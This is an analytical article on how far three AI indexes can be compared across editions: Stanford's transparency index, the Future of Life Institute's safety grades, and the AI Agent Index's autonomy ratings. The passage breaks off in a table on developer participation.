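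Other changes make points easier to get. The team now asks for only the five largest sources of training data, rather than all of them, and was lenient about how companies ranked them. If only a supplier has the information, such as the energy use of a rented data center, a company can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. For the first time, the team also sent companies an example of a satisfactory disclosure for each indicator. Almost all of IBM's disclosures follow the format of these examples. IBM earned its 95 points with genuine disclosures, six of them for facts that no other company published, but a company with an example to follow has a better chance of earning points than it had in 2024.

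The published averages don't show whether the harder or the easier changes mattered more, but comparing companies gets around part of the problem. Meta and Amazon both wrote their own reports in both years and faced the same revisions. Meta lost 29 points and Amazon 2, whereas the drops would have been similar if the new questions had simply been harder for everyone. Meta lost 8 points on the resources used to build the model, 13 on the model itself and 8 on its use. Those losses are too widespread to be explained convincingly by the revised list suiting Amazon better, for instance by asking more about subjects that Amazon documents well. This is decent evidence that Meta became less open relative to Amazon, though it doesn't show whether Amazon became more or less open.

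The most direct test would be a core score based on the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues mention the nine but don't give a separate score for them or list them in the paper's text. Readers can't identify them by name, because at least a dozen names appear word for word in both lists, so some of those indicators must have new definitions or scoring notes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index data repository provides scores and definitions for each indicator in the 2024 edition, and the team has published the full 2025 reports, so the material for a core score exists.

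Such a score would be coarse. Nine indicators for nine companies make 81 yes-or-no decisions, so one company gaining or losing one point would move the group's core score by 1.2 percentage points and its own by 11. The nine indicators could still show whether the repeat companies had moved sharply in one direction. The team calls fixing both companies and indicators the most controlled comparison, so it is a pity that they used these indicators only to discuss examples.

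Findings about which subjects are most opaque seem to hold up better across the revision than the averages do. Companies scored lowest on the resources that go into a model in both 2024 (46% of available points) and 2025 (27%). Scores for training data have been low in every edition. Companies scored 20% on the data section in 2023 and 34% in 2024. Two sections largely replaced it in 2025, and companies scored 31% on disclosing how they acquire data and 15% on disclosing properties such as its size and languages. The 2025 percentages aren't comparable with the earlier ones, but the team found under both the old and new questions that most developers reveal little about their training data.

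### Facts that companies stopped publishing

The firmest evidence of declining transparency comes from Wan and colleagues' comparison of what companies disclosed on the same subject in 2024 and 2025. They found cases where a company had published a fact about its old flagship model but withheld it for the new one. Unlike the index scores, this comparison doesn't depend on how the team worded an indicator or how strictly it scored.

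In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for GPT-4. In 2025 it named no provider for its o3 model, although 9 of the 13 companies in that edition named theirs. OpenAI also became vaguer about how it enforces its rules for users. The GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's document on the model's testing and safeguards, described a mix of human reviewers and automated systems, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. The o3 system card mentioned little more than that the model can refuse to call the image generator if a request may violate OpenAI's policies.

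AI21 finished third in the 2025 edition despite disclosing less than it once had about several basic facts. For Jurassic-2, it had disclosed the computing power used in training (6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations), the energy consumed (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours), the resulting emissions (200 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide, according to Bommasani and colleagues; the later paper's "2 – 300" looks like a misprint) and the size of the training data (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process). For its 2025 model, Jamba 1.6, AI21 gave none of these figures and instead mentioned its computing suppliers' sustainability programs. AI21 had first published the emissions figure during the 2024 scoring process, so at least one gain that the index produced that year was lost by the next edition.

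Meta's technical report on Llama 2 included the kinds of behavior the company had tried to prevent in the model. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and didn't disclose that information elsewhere. It also stopped disclosing the stages of training, the objective of each stage and the instructions given to people who created training data. In 2024 Meta said it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but no longer the number of chips.

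Mistral, a French developer, is a weaker example. It lost the point for open model weights because anyone could download its 2024 flagship, Mistral 7B, but not its 2025 flagship, Medium 3. A company can sell one closed model and still release others openly, so an index that scores one model per company can't show whether the company has become less open overall.

In each of these cases, the company published less about a new model than it had about an earlier one. None is shown to have withdrawn information it had already published. Wan and colleagues suggest commercial reasons for this, as AI has turned from a research field into a market. Google, for example, told them that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

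These cases are examples of regressions, though, and the paper doesn't count the gains. Companies also became more open in some areas. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed in 2025 how they protect their models' weights from theft, some for the first time in response to the index's questions, and IBM reported that its model cost about $10 million. The examples show that OpenAI, AI21 and Meta became less open on particular subjects, but without a full count of facts gained and lost, they don't show that the nine repeat companies became less open overall.

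Disclosures about computing power come closest to such a tally. In 2024 six companies disclosed new information about how much computing power they had used to build their models. In 2025 only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount used in the final training run. The drop from six to two is only a rough guide, because the two groups of companies differ and some of the 2024 disclosures may have been too thin to earn a point. It is consistent with the individual case of AI21, though, and at least two developers were still willing to publish the figure.

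## What the AI Safety Index's letter grades can be compared on

Since mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute has revised the questions in its AI Safety Index far less than the Stanford team revised its own for its 2025 edition. The index's grades are still hard to compare over time because outside experts decide how much each question counts, and readers see only the average of their grades. A company's grade can change because new experts joined, or because the same experts weighed the same facts differently.

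### How evidence becomes a grade

The institute's staff choose the indicators and the companies. They sort public documents, news reports, test results and the companies' questionnaire answers into grading sheets for the six domains. The sheets describe what each indicator covers and why it matters, and contain the evidence on every company.

For the December 2025 edition, the experts received the sheets on 10 November, two days after the cut-off for evidence, and had until 20 November to grade. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise. The Future of Life Institute says the sheets describe absolute grading standards, so in principle every company could earn an A.

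The institute converts the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. It averages the experts' grades in each domain (at least three experts per domain in December 2025) and then averages the six domains with equal weight. For OpenAI in that edition, the sum was

(3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) / 6 = 2.31,

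with the domains in this order: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

The panel and the list of indicators have changed with every edition.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Domains | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Evidence cut-off | (published 11 December 2024) | 24 June 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 3 June 2026 |
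| Experts | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Experts who left | | Yoshua Bengio, Atoosa Kasirzadeh | None | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jessica Newman |
| Experts who joined | | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Sharon Li, Yi Zeng | Robert Trager |

Four experts have served on every panel: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) is a poor starting point for a series because the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 for the next edition. According to the United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert*, Anthropic received a C in 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. All five got better grades in July 2025, which could reflect better practices, the shorter list of indicators or the new panel. The institute's own press release, *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025),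 still put a change of rank between the two editions in its headline, although Google DeepMind's grade had risen from D+ to C-.

The three later editions are more alike, and their overall scores are below.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
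| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | | | 0.33 (F) |

### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between December 2025 and July 2026, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. A C+ is worth 2.3, and all the published grades are consistent with a rule that a company must reach a letter's full value to receive it. OpenAI was 0.01 above the C+ value in December and 0.02 below it in July, so its grade dropped to a C. Over the three editions, its score rose by 0.21 and then fell by 0.03, although the changes look equal in its letter grades (C, C+, C).

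The Future of Life Institute's scorecard compares each grade with the previous one and prints a downward arrow for OpenAI. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but both kept the same letter and have no arrow. The institute's staff seem to have made a mistake with OpenAI's grade, because the full July 2026 report gives it a C in the scorecard and a C+ in the text, with the same score of 2.28.

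If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter instead of rounding down, OpenAI would have received a C+ both times. Anthropic would have received a B- in all three editions, since 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66 are much closer to 2.7 than to 2.3. The institute's observation that no company scored above a C+ is partly a result of its rounding rule.

Small changes in grading can move a score by 0.03. In a domain with three graders, each expert's grade makes up one-eighteenth of a company's overall score. If one of the three had given OpenAI a grade one step lower in December, such as a C- instead of a C, its overall score would have fallen by 0.3 / 18, or about 0.017, to 2.29, and its overall grade would have been a C. With six graders in every domain, it would have taken two such changes to lower the overall grade to a C.

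OpenAI's total barely changed between the two editions, but its grades in individual domains moved more. They fell from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B- in information sharing. They rose from C- to C in current harms and from D to D+ in existential safety, and stayed at C+ in safety frameworks. As the institute reports, OpenAI now leads in risk assessment, but this is because Anthropic's grade fell further than OpenAI's.

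### What a change of experts can do

Two of the eight experts left after December 2025 and one joined. Suppose eight experts grade every domain and one of them usually grades a full letter higher than the rest. If someone of average strictness replaces that expert, every company's score falls by 0.125 (1.0 / 8), about four times the drop in OpenAI's score. The individual grades are confidential, so nobody outside the institute can check whether anything like this happened.

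The experts disagree on matters that affect grades. In the governance domain in July 2026, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. An expert who treats missing evidence as a failure will grade these companies lower than one who treats it as neutral. The difference matters most at the bottom of the scale, where a D- and an F are 0.7 points apart, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 for all other neighboring grades.

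Risk assessment is the best available test of whether the panel's standards have stayed constant, because this domain has had the same six indicators since July 2025, apart from a small change to one title. The seven companies in all three editions received the following grades in this domain.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
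| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | D+ | F |
| xAI | F | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |

Six of the seven grades rose in December 2025, and five of those six fell back in July 2026. Some of these shifts may reflect real changes at the companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute says that xAI and Z.ai shared more about their risk assessments in late 2025. But Anthropic's grade rose in the same edition where the institute criticized it for leaving out a human uplift trial, which measures whether a model makes people better at causing serious harm. According to the institute, Anthropic had been the only company to run such trials for biological risks in July 2025. A shared cause, such as a more lenient panel in December, would explain the common rise and fall more simply than several companies improving and then getting worse together.

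The experts' reading material also changed in December 2025, when the staff added notes on Chinese regulation to the grading sheets to help experts judge Chinese companies in light of the laws they operate under. The staff also compared the indicators with the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. DeepSeek's overall score rose by 0.65 in that edition and Z.ai's by 0.50, the two largest gains in the table. The notes may have contributed, as may the arrival of Zeng, who works on AI governance in Beijing. But the notes can't explain why both companies' scores fell in July 2026, because the staff still provided notes of this kind.

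For July 2026 the staff added the requirements of new state laws in California, New York and Illinois. They also asked companies for more detail about their financial ties to the outside groups that test their models. The institute says the legal comparisons don't set thresholds for grades. Still, experts may judge a company's testing more harshly when they see it next to a legal requirement, and may give the same tests less credit if they learn that the company paid its evaluators.

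### Stable indicators with movable weights

The institute says it has kept its indicators largely stable, which is a fair description of the list. The July 2026 edition keeps all 35 indicators from December 2025 and adds two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. Three of the six domains (risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety) have had the same 14 indicators between them since July 2025.

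The change between July and December 2025 was somewhat bigger. The institute says it kept 32 of 34 indicators, replaced two discontinued security tests with a set of benchmarks and added three indicators on companies' public commitments. That would make 36 indicators, but the edition has 35. The published lists show that it kept 31 of 33. (The Future of Life Institute also gives 34 in its two-page summary of the July 2025 edition, so the miscount probably began there.)

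One of those 31 indicators, on lobbying, was moved from governance in July 2025 to information sharing in December and given a new title. Anthropic, which the experts considered relatively supportive of regulation, then fell from A- to B- in governance, even though the institute said in the same edition that Anthropic had made progress in that area. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all of which the experts criticized for lobbying against safety laws, rose in governance. Other things happened in those months, including OpenAI's restructuring, which one expert thought had turned out better than expected. But moving the indicator would produce this pattern, so governance grades from July 2025 shouldn't be compared with later ones.

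Moving an indicator to another domain also changes its weight, because all six domains count equally but contain between four and ten indicators. If an expert weighs all the indicators in a domain equally, each one counts for 1/24 of the overall grade in a domain of four and 1/60 in a domain of ten. For such an expert, lobbying's weight halved when it moved from governance, where it was one of five indicators, to information sharing, where it became one of ten. Publishing system prompts, the standing instructions companies give their models, also lost weight when the information-sharing domain grew from six indicators to ten.

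The two indicators added in July 2026 could have changed a company's overall score by more than OpenAI's fell. Both are in the current harms domain, which now has nine indicators. If an expert weighted all nine equally, a company that deserved a C on the seven old indicators and an F on the two new ones would average 1.56 in the domain instead of 2.0, and its overall score would fall by 0.07. Researchers can't recalculate scores without the new indicators, as they could in a points-based index, because the experts never grade single indicators.

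The actual effect may have been smaller, because experts who choose their own weights can take a problem into account before it has its own indicator. In December 2025, before the incident indicator existed, they were already urging OpenAI to do more to prevent suicides and psychosis among users, so some of them may not have changed how they graded when the institute added it. OpenAI's grade for current harms rose in the edition that added the indicator, although the experts cited a lawsuit over a user's death.

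A single letter grade can also reflect both improvements and setbacks. In July 2026 Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and the experts judged the framework the most detailed in the industry. Yet one of them wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development unilaterally had undermined such frameworks everywhere. Readers who saw only the higher grade would miss the weakened pledge, which the institute treated as a main finding of the edition.

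### The case for expert judgment

Grades from a fixed checklist would be easier to compare over time, but a checklist would miss much of what the institute wants to measure. For example, xAI would probably get a point for the numerical risk thresholds in its safety framework. In July 2026 the experts noticed that no procedure connects those thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, and called them effectively non-binding. The institute could add a yes-or-no question about this gap once somebody had found it, but companies will keep writing policies with gaps that nobody has anticipated.

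Relying on expert judgment also makes an index harder to game. IBM could follow the Stanford team's sample disclosures almost line by line, but a company that wants a better grade from the institute's panel has to persuade several experts who may each care about something different. The institute says it keeps individual grades confidential so that the experts can be candid. This is a reasonable concern, because researchers in the field often depend on the companies being graded for access to models.

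The institute has good reasons for using a panel, but it could publish more about the panel's grades without naming anyone. Six of the seven experts who graded in July 2026 had also graded in December 2025. The institute could publish a second set of averages based only on those six and on the domains each of them graded both times, which would remove most of the effect of turnover. It could also publish the range of grades in each domain, so that readers could see whether a C reflects agreement or a split between Bs and Ds. Neither step would show whether the returning experts had become stricter. The institute would need to have experts grade something like V-Dem's invented cases again in each edition to find that out.

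### Comparisons that hold up

Comparing companies within one edition is sounder than comparing one company's grades across editions, because a strict panel is likely to be strict with everyone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came first, second and third in each of the three recent editions, with Google DeepMind always at least half a point ahead of the fourth-placed company. Existential safety was the lowest-graded domain for each of these three companies in all three editions. The three panels had partly different members, so these results probably don't depend on who was grading.

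Ranks below third place are much less reliable. Axios reported that in July 2026 Meta climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December 2025, so a tiny improvement could have produced Meta's climb. But Meta's score rose by 0.22 points while most other companies' scores fell, which is better evidence of improvement than its change in rank.

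xAI's loss of 0.52 is too large to blame on a slightly stricter panel, given that the same panel left Anthropic's score almost unchanged. Its biggest losses were in governance and information sharing, and some of them may reflect the fact that xAI didn't return the questionnaire this time. DeepSeek lost 0.55, but this mostly reversed its gain in the previous edition, and over the whole year it gained 0.10. A reader who had seen only the last two editions would think that DeepSeek's safety practices had collapsed.

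Comparing the industry average across editions requires the same care as comparing Stanford's. The average for all companies fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but 0.12 of that drop came from adding Mistral, which finished last. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and xAI and DeepSeek account for about four-fifths of their combined loss. The other six lost an average of 0.04, which is too little to interpret. A change in which companies are graded could also affect the average in the next edition. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when staff chose the companies for July 2026, and the institute kept it for only one more edition. Without DeepSeek, the July 2026 average would have been 0.10 higher.

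The facts behind the grades are often easier to compare than the grades. In July and December 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index with a public whistleblowing policy. By July 2026, Anthropic had published one too. Anthropic had also been the only company in the index that didn't train on customers' conversations by default, but it began doing so in August 2025. Four companies weakened their pledges to pause development. These changes don't depend on the panel, and researchers could track such facts for every company across editions because the institute publishes its grading sheets.

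### Inputs that other groups maintain

By a rough count, ten of the 37 indicators in July 2026 relied heavily on work by organizations outside the institute. The four indicators on safety frameworks follow categories developed by SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, and for July 2026 SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind its own ratings. Four more are sets of benchmarks that outside researchers maintain. A group that supports AI whistleblowers helped analyze the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies, and the website AI Lab Watch provided a list of companies' published safety research.

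This saves the staff a lot of work and gives the experts better evidence than a small team could produce. But other people's decisions can also break the series. If SaferAI reorganized its categories, for instance, the institute would have to either adopt the new ones and lose comparability in a sixth of the overall grade, or maintain the old ones itself.

A change of benchmarks has already caused one break in the series. In July 2025 the current harms domain included two security tests, one from the UK government's AI Security Institute and one from the technology company Cisco, which the index's staff couldn't repeat on newer models. In December the Future of Life Institute replaced them with tests from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, which helped run them on the latest models. OpenAI's grade in the domain fell from B to C-, a loss of at least 1.2 points. By then the experts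 were also worried about chatbots' role in suicides, so readers can't tell from the published grades how much of the fall came from the new tests. The new tests are better suited to a long series because they can be repeated, provided the center keeps running them on each new generation of models.

AI Lab Watch is an example of an outside source that stopped without a replacement. Zach Stein-Perlman created the site to evaluate how leading AI companies try to prevent catastrophic risks. It was last updated on 15 September 2025, less than eight weeks before the cut-off for the December edition, and was more than eight months out of date by the cut-off for July 2026. His second site, AI Safety Claims, was last updated on 1 September 2025. In December the institute still described the two projects as regularly providing detailed evaluations, but in July it credited them with having offered inspiration.

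The institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list for its indicator on technical safety research, one of four in the existential safety domain. Stein-Perlman selected the research on the list up to September 2025, and the institute's staff add later research and work by companies that the site never covered. If the staff count more kinds of paper as safety research than Stein-Perlman did, companies will appear to have published more of it since late 2025. If the staff search less thoroughly, companies will appear to have cut back. The staff could measure the difference by compiling their own list for the first half of 2025 and comparing it with Stein-Perlman's.

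## What catalogues of AI agents can say about rising autonomy

The AI Agent Index doesn't score or grade products, so it avoids some of the problems that make the other two indexes hard to compare over time. But the claim on its front page that autonomy levels are rising can't come from comparing its two editions, because only the 2025 edition records those levels.

### Two lists with little in common

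| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence cut-off | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2025 |
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Developers | 49 systems from companies, 18 from academic groups | All from companies |
| Least autonomy accepted | More agency than the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT | L2 on a five-level scale |
| Specialist agents | Yes, including coding, research and robotics | No |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
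| Annotators | Several of the paper's 15 authors | Seven of the paper's nine authors |
| Autonomy level | Not recorded | Recorded |

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe *The 2025 AI Agent Index* as a revision of the first edition rather than a repeat. For the first edition, researchers looked for systems that could pursue a goal without exact instructions, plan ahead and act with little human involvement. They also used their discretion to include a few systems that leading companies had announced but not released, such as Google's Project Mariner.

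The rules for 2025 were stricter. A product had to be available to the public, usable without programming skills and able to handle general tasks. It also had to meet at least one measure of prominence, such as 10,000 online searches, 20,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

This change of membership makes even simple percentages misleading. Five of the 67 systems in the first edition (7%) had published results of internal safety tests, as had five of the 30 products in the second (17%). The share more than doubled because the team had dropped the academic projects and small developers.

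The fields changed almost as much as the products. An appendix to the 2025 paper compares the two lists of fields and counts nine unchanged, 16 derived from old ones, 16 new and eight deleted. The first three figures add up to 41, but the 2025 list has 45 fields. The mistake may be in the count of derived fields. A diagram by Staufer and colleagues shows five old fields split into twelve and five others merged into two. If the team also modified six fields, there would be 20 derived fields, and the totals would match the 33 fields in the earlier list and the 45 in the 2025 list. Either way, only a fifth of the 2025 fields are the same as before, and autonomy is not among them.

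The team checked its candidates against the first edition but doesn't say how many products are in both. At least one product is in both editions, Salesforce's Agentforce, a service for building customer-service and sales agents. Release dates also give a rough upper limit. Only 12 of the 30 products came out before Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which was released in February 2025. Those 12 include ChatGPT, which other systems had to be more agentic than to qualify in 2024, and IBM's watsonx, which the first team rejected as no more agentic than ChatGPT. That leaves about ten possible matches, or fewer if the first team also left out some of the others. The researchers have published entries for all 67 systems, so they could easily list the products that appear in both editions.

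Agentforce is hard to compare across years even though it appears in both the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Agent Index. The 2024 entry, *Agentforce Agents*, reports that outside firms simulated attacks on the product to make it produce biased or toxic text. The 2025 entry, *Agentforce*, lists "None found" under third-party testing. Salesforce may have taken the information down, or the second team may have overlooked it or decided that it didn't meet the new definition. The entries also give different release dates, 14 October and 12 September 2024, perhaps because one team used the date of availability and the other the date of the announcement.

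### How the researchers assigned autonomy levels

The autonomy scale describes the role left to the user. It comes from a 2025 paper by Kevin Feng, one of the index's authors, and two colleagues.

| Level | User's role | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and work together |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent takes the initiative over longer periods and consults the user |
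| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it runs into an obstacle |
| L5 | Observer | The user has no means of getting involved |

The researchers assigned autonomy levels from public material such as product documentation, company blogs and demonstration videos. Where they could, they opened accounts and looked at the interface, but they didn't run tests to see when an agent stops to ask for permission. The levels therefore depend on how companies describe their products. If a company added a page about an approval step that had always existed, its agent might get a lower level the following year.

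Each specialist was responsible for particular fields across all 30 products. This works well for comparisons within the edition, because the same person interprets the scale for every agent. But a new specialist who interprets it differently could shift all the levels at once in the next edition.

A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team also used a language model to look for errors. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 entries, or 2.7%. This low rate is little evidence that the autonomy ratings are reliable, since many of the other fields are plain facts, such as a web address or a parent company, on which people rarely disagree. Staufer and colleagues don't report how often two people working separately would choose the same autonomy level.

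### Autonomy by type of product

The team found that autonomy differed across the three types of product. Chat assistants mostly operate at L1 to L3. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, for example, carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, operate at L4 to L5. Once users give Perplexity's Comet browser a task, they can't easily steer it until it finishes.

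Enterprise platforms, which businesses use to build their own agents, have two ratings. The platform's AI assistance works at L1 or L2 while a customer designs an agent. The finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, and a new email or a database change can start it without anyone's involvement. Agentforce's design tool is rated L1, and the resulting agent is rated L3 to L4.

Some products don't fit these ranges neatly. The team counts Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent as chat products, but both reach L4. Perplexity's chat product is at L2 in ordinary use and L5 in Deep Research mode. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, is at L2 to L4, below the range for its type.

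The boundaries between types are uncertain too. In the paper, the researchers cite Comet and Browser Use as two of the five browser agents that leave users little chance to intervene. On the website, they list Browser Use as an enterprise product and give the five browser agents as Comet, Atlas, Opera Neon and products from Alibaba and ByteDance. With only five products in the group, moving one in or out could noticeably change the group's typical level of autonomy, even if no agent had become more or less autonomous.

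### Blank safety fields

The researchers found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries (eight fields for each of 30 products), or 56%. Only about 8% of entries in the other fields were blank. Safety information was missing from 66% of entries for enterprise products, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. The most autonomous types of product are therefore the least documented, and this worrying result doesn't depend on any comparison over time.

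Some of the 135 blanks may not reflect secrecy, though. One of the eight fields covers known security incidents, and its 22 blanks may mean only that nothing has gone wrong. Without that field, 113 of 210 entries are blank, or 54%, so the finding barely changes. But the field would distort a trend over time, because a new incident can fill a blank and make the product look better documented. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight fields, and one of those entries is a cyber-espionage campaign that used it.

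Staufer and colleagues offer the 2025 edition as a baseline for measuring later improvements or setbacks in transparency. It could serve as one if they keep the eight fields and publish a separate total that excludes incidents. They would also need to resolve some inconsistent counts. For example, they say in one place that four agents have their own system cards, and in another that only ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use do. If the next edition reported three, readers couldn't tell whether the number had gone up or down.

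The blanks can't be compared with those in the first edition. In 2024 the researchers wrote "None" or "Unknown" when they had no information. In 2025 they wrote "None found" instead, and used "None" only when they had confirmed that something didn't exist.

### The claim that autonomy is rising

On the website's methodology page, Staufer and colleagues write that agent releases are accelerating, "with autonomy levels rising in parallel". In support, they say that 24 of the 30 products came out or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025, and they give the autonomy levels for each type of agent. Neither measures a change in autonomy, because the first covers release and update dates and the second describes only the end of 2025. The move from L1 or L2 to L3–L5 reported for enterprise agents describes two stages in the use of the same product, not a change over time.

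The researchers identify a lack of safety information and a faster pace of new releases as the two trends across both editions, and don't include rising autonomy.

The website's claim probably rests on the order in which today's products appeared. In the paper's release chart, the four oldest are ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude, all chat products. Four of the five browser agents came out in 2025. A plot of autonomy against release date would therefore show a rise.

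A plot of autonomy level against release date would pair the date a product first appeared with what it could do in December 2025. Perplexity came out in 2022 and added its agentic features later, so its L5 rating does not apply to the 2022 product. The AI Agent Index's *Mobile-Agent* entry, on Alibaba's phone-operating agent, lists a first release in March 2024 but describes version 3, from August 2025.

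A list of current products also leaves out those that have disappeared. Suppose companies release eight agents in each of two years, and in both years four are at L2 and four at L5. Three of the first year's L5 agents then fail because customers don't trust them. A researcher who lists the surviving products at the end of the second year will find five from the first year, including one at L5, and all eight from the second, including four at L5. Releases will seem to have risen from five to eight, and the share at L5 from 20% to 50%, although neither changed.

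Some early autonomous agents really are missing from the 2025 list:

- AutoGPT, a 2023 project that set a language model to work toward a goal by itself, is in neither edition. The first team classed it as a development framework, and the second considered it but left it out.
- Project Mariner, Google's browser agent, was in the first edition but not the second.
- OpenAI's Operator, another browser agent, came out just after the first cut-off date, and it wasn't among the 95 candidates for the second edition.

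With these three included, high autonomy would appear earlier in the record and the rise would look less steep. But the 2025 rules exclude anything below L2, so the list also leaves out the many simple chatbots of earlier years. Including them would make the past look less autonomous and the rise steeper. The two biases may not cancel out, and the index doesn't contain the information needed to measure either.

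Autonomy has probably risen all the same. The best evidence comes from products that have existed throughout. ChatGPT could only hold a conversation when it came out in 2022. By the end of 2025, OpenAI also offered ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites and asks for approval at sensitive steps such as paying. Because this comparison follows one company's service, it doesn't depend on which other products survived. But it shows only that more autonomous options have become available, not how quickly autonomy has risen or how many people use those options.

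### What a repeatable series would need

A series on autonomy would need written rules for choosing a level, and two people should apply them separately before comparing their answers. The boundary between L4 and L5, for example, is unclear without such rules. At L5 the user has no means of getting involved, but 20 of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. None of those 20 can be at L5 while the stop button works if using it counts as involvement, though many more could qualify if it doesn't. The team could choose either rule as long as it used the same one in every edition.

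The researchers would also have to rate the older products. This is feasible because both teams saved archived copies of most of their web sources, and the first team chose copies from as close as possible to the end of 2024. Rating all 67 systems on one scale would take 67 decisions, compared with the more than 2,200 entries the first team filled in. Where the archived pages don't show a system's level, researchers should record it as unknown, because treating it as L1 would create a false rise in autonomy.

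Such a review might find, for example, that Agentforce's autonomy stayed in the same range from 2024 to 2025. According to its 2024 entry, customers could tell their agents when to hand a task over to a human, which sounds like L3 or L4, as in 2025. One product proves little, but a few dozen matched ratings would be better evidence than anything now on the website.

Many products can run at more than one level of autonomy, so the series also needs a rule for which settings to rate. Claude Code normally asks before it edits files or runs commands, but a user can turn on automatic approval and let it take many steps alone. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform for sales and marketing agents, requires approval by default but reaches L5 when a customer sets an agent to start automatically. The 2025 team rated the most capable version that a customer could easily set up on such platforms. If a later team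 rated the default settings instead, autonomy would seem to fall.

The simplest solution is to record both the default and the highest level of autonomy. The default shows what a company expects most customers to use, and the highest level shows what it permits. Neither shows how often customers actually choose each setting, and usually only the companies have those figures.

Each dated version should have its own row, so that a 2025 update doesn't overwrite a 2024 product. Withdrawn products should stay in the data with an end date. New products should enter under the same rule each time, and the team should also publish results for a fixed panel of products. Following some products below L2 would also help, because an index that admits only autonomous agents can't show whether those agents are becoming a larger part of the market.

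Results should be reported as shares, such as the percentage of products whose highest setting is L4 or above. Averaging the levels would treat the step from L1 to L2 as equal to the step from L4 to L5, and nothing in the scale supports that.

Even in a well-kept series, agents would eventually reach L5, the top of the scale. An agent that searches the web unsupervised for ten minutes and one that works unsupervised on a software project for a week can both be at L5. If agents take on longer and more consequential work, their levels might stay the same while users give up far more control. Recording the longest task that a company says its agent can complete alone would partly make up for this.

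### Other catalogues of agents

No other catalogue shows whether agents are becoming more autonomous. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which Staufer and colleagues used to check their list of candidates, collects agents' results on nine benchmarks. It can show whether newer agents complete more tasks, but a very capable agent may still ask for approval at every step. Its advantage is that researchers can run old and new agents on the same tasks, provided the old ones still work.

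Commercial directories cover far more products in much less detail. AIAgentsList has over 600 entries, and E2B's directory gives each agent a one-line description and a few tags, such as "coding" or "multi-agent". These tags are too vague to show how much control a user keeps. The number of entries could also grow because a directory loosens its definition of an agent or because more companies ask for a listing.

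The directories could still help correct for missing products. If researchers found archived copies from 2023 and 2024, they could draw a random sample of the agents listed in them, look up the agents' old documentation and rate them by the current rules. The sample would include agents that later failed as well as those that survived, but it would still miss any that the directories had not listed.

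## How far developers cooperate, and what that does to the scores

The publishers of all three indexes ask companies for different amounts of help. The Stanford team wants a written answer on each of 100 indicators. In 2025 it gave companies four weeks to write their reports, with up to two more on request. The Future of Life Institute emails a survey, which had 35 questions in 2026. The agent researchers fill in every entry themselves and give developers four weeks to correct it. The participation rates below can therefore be compared only within an index.

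### Who took part

| Index and edition | What companies could contribute | Asked | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
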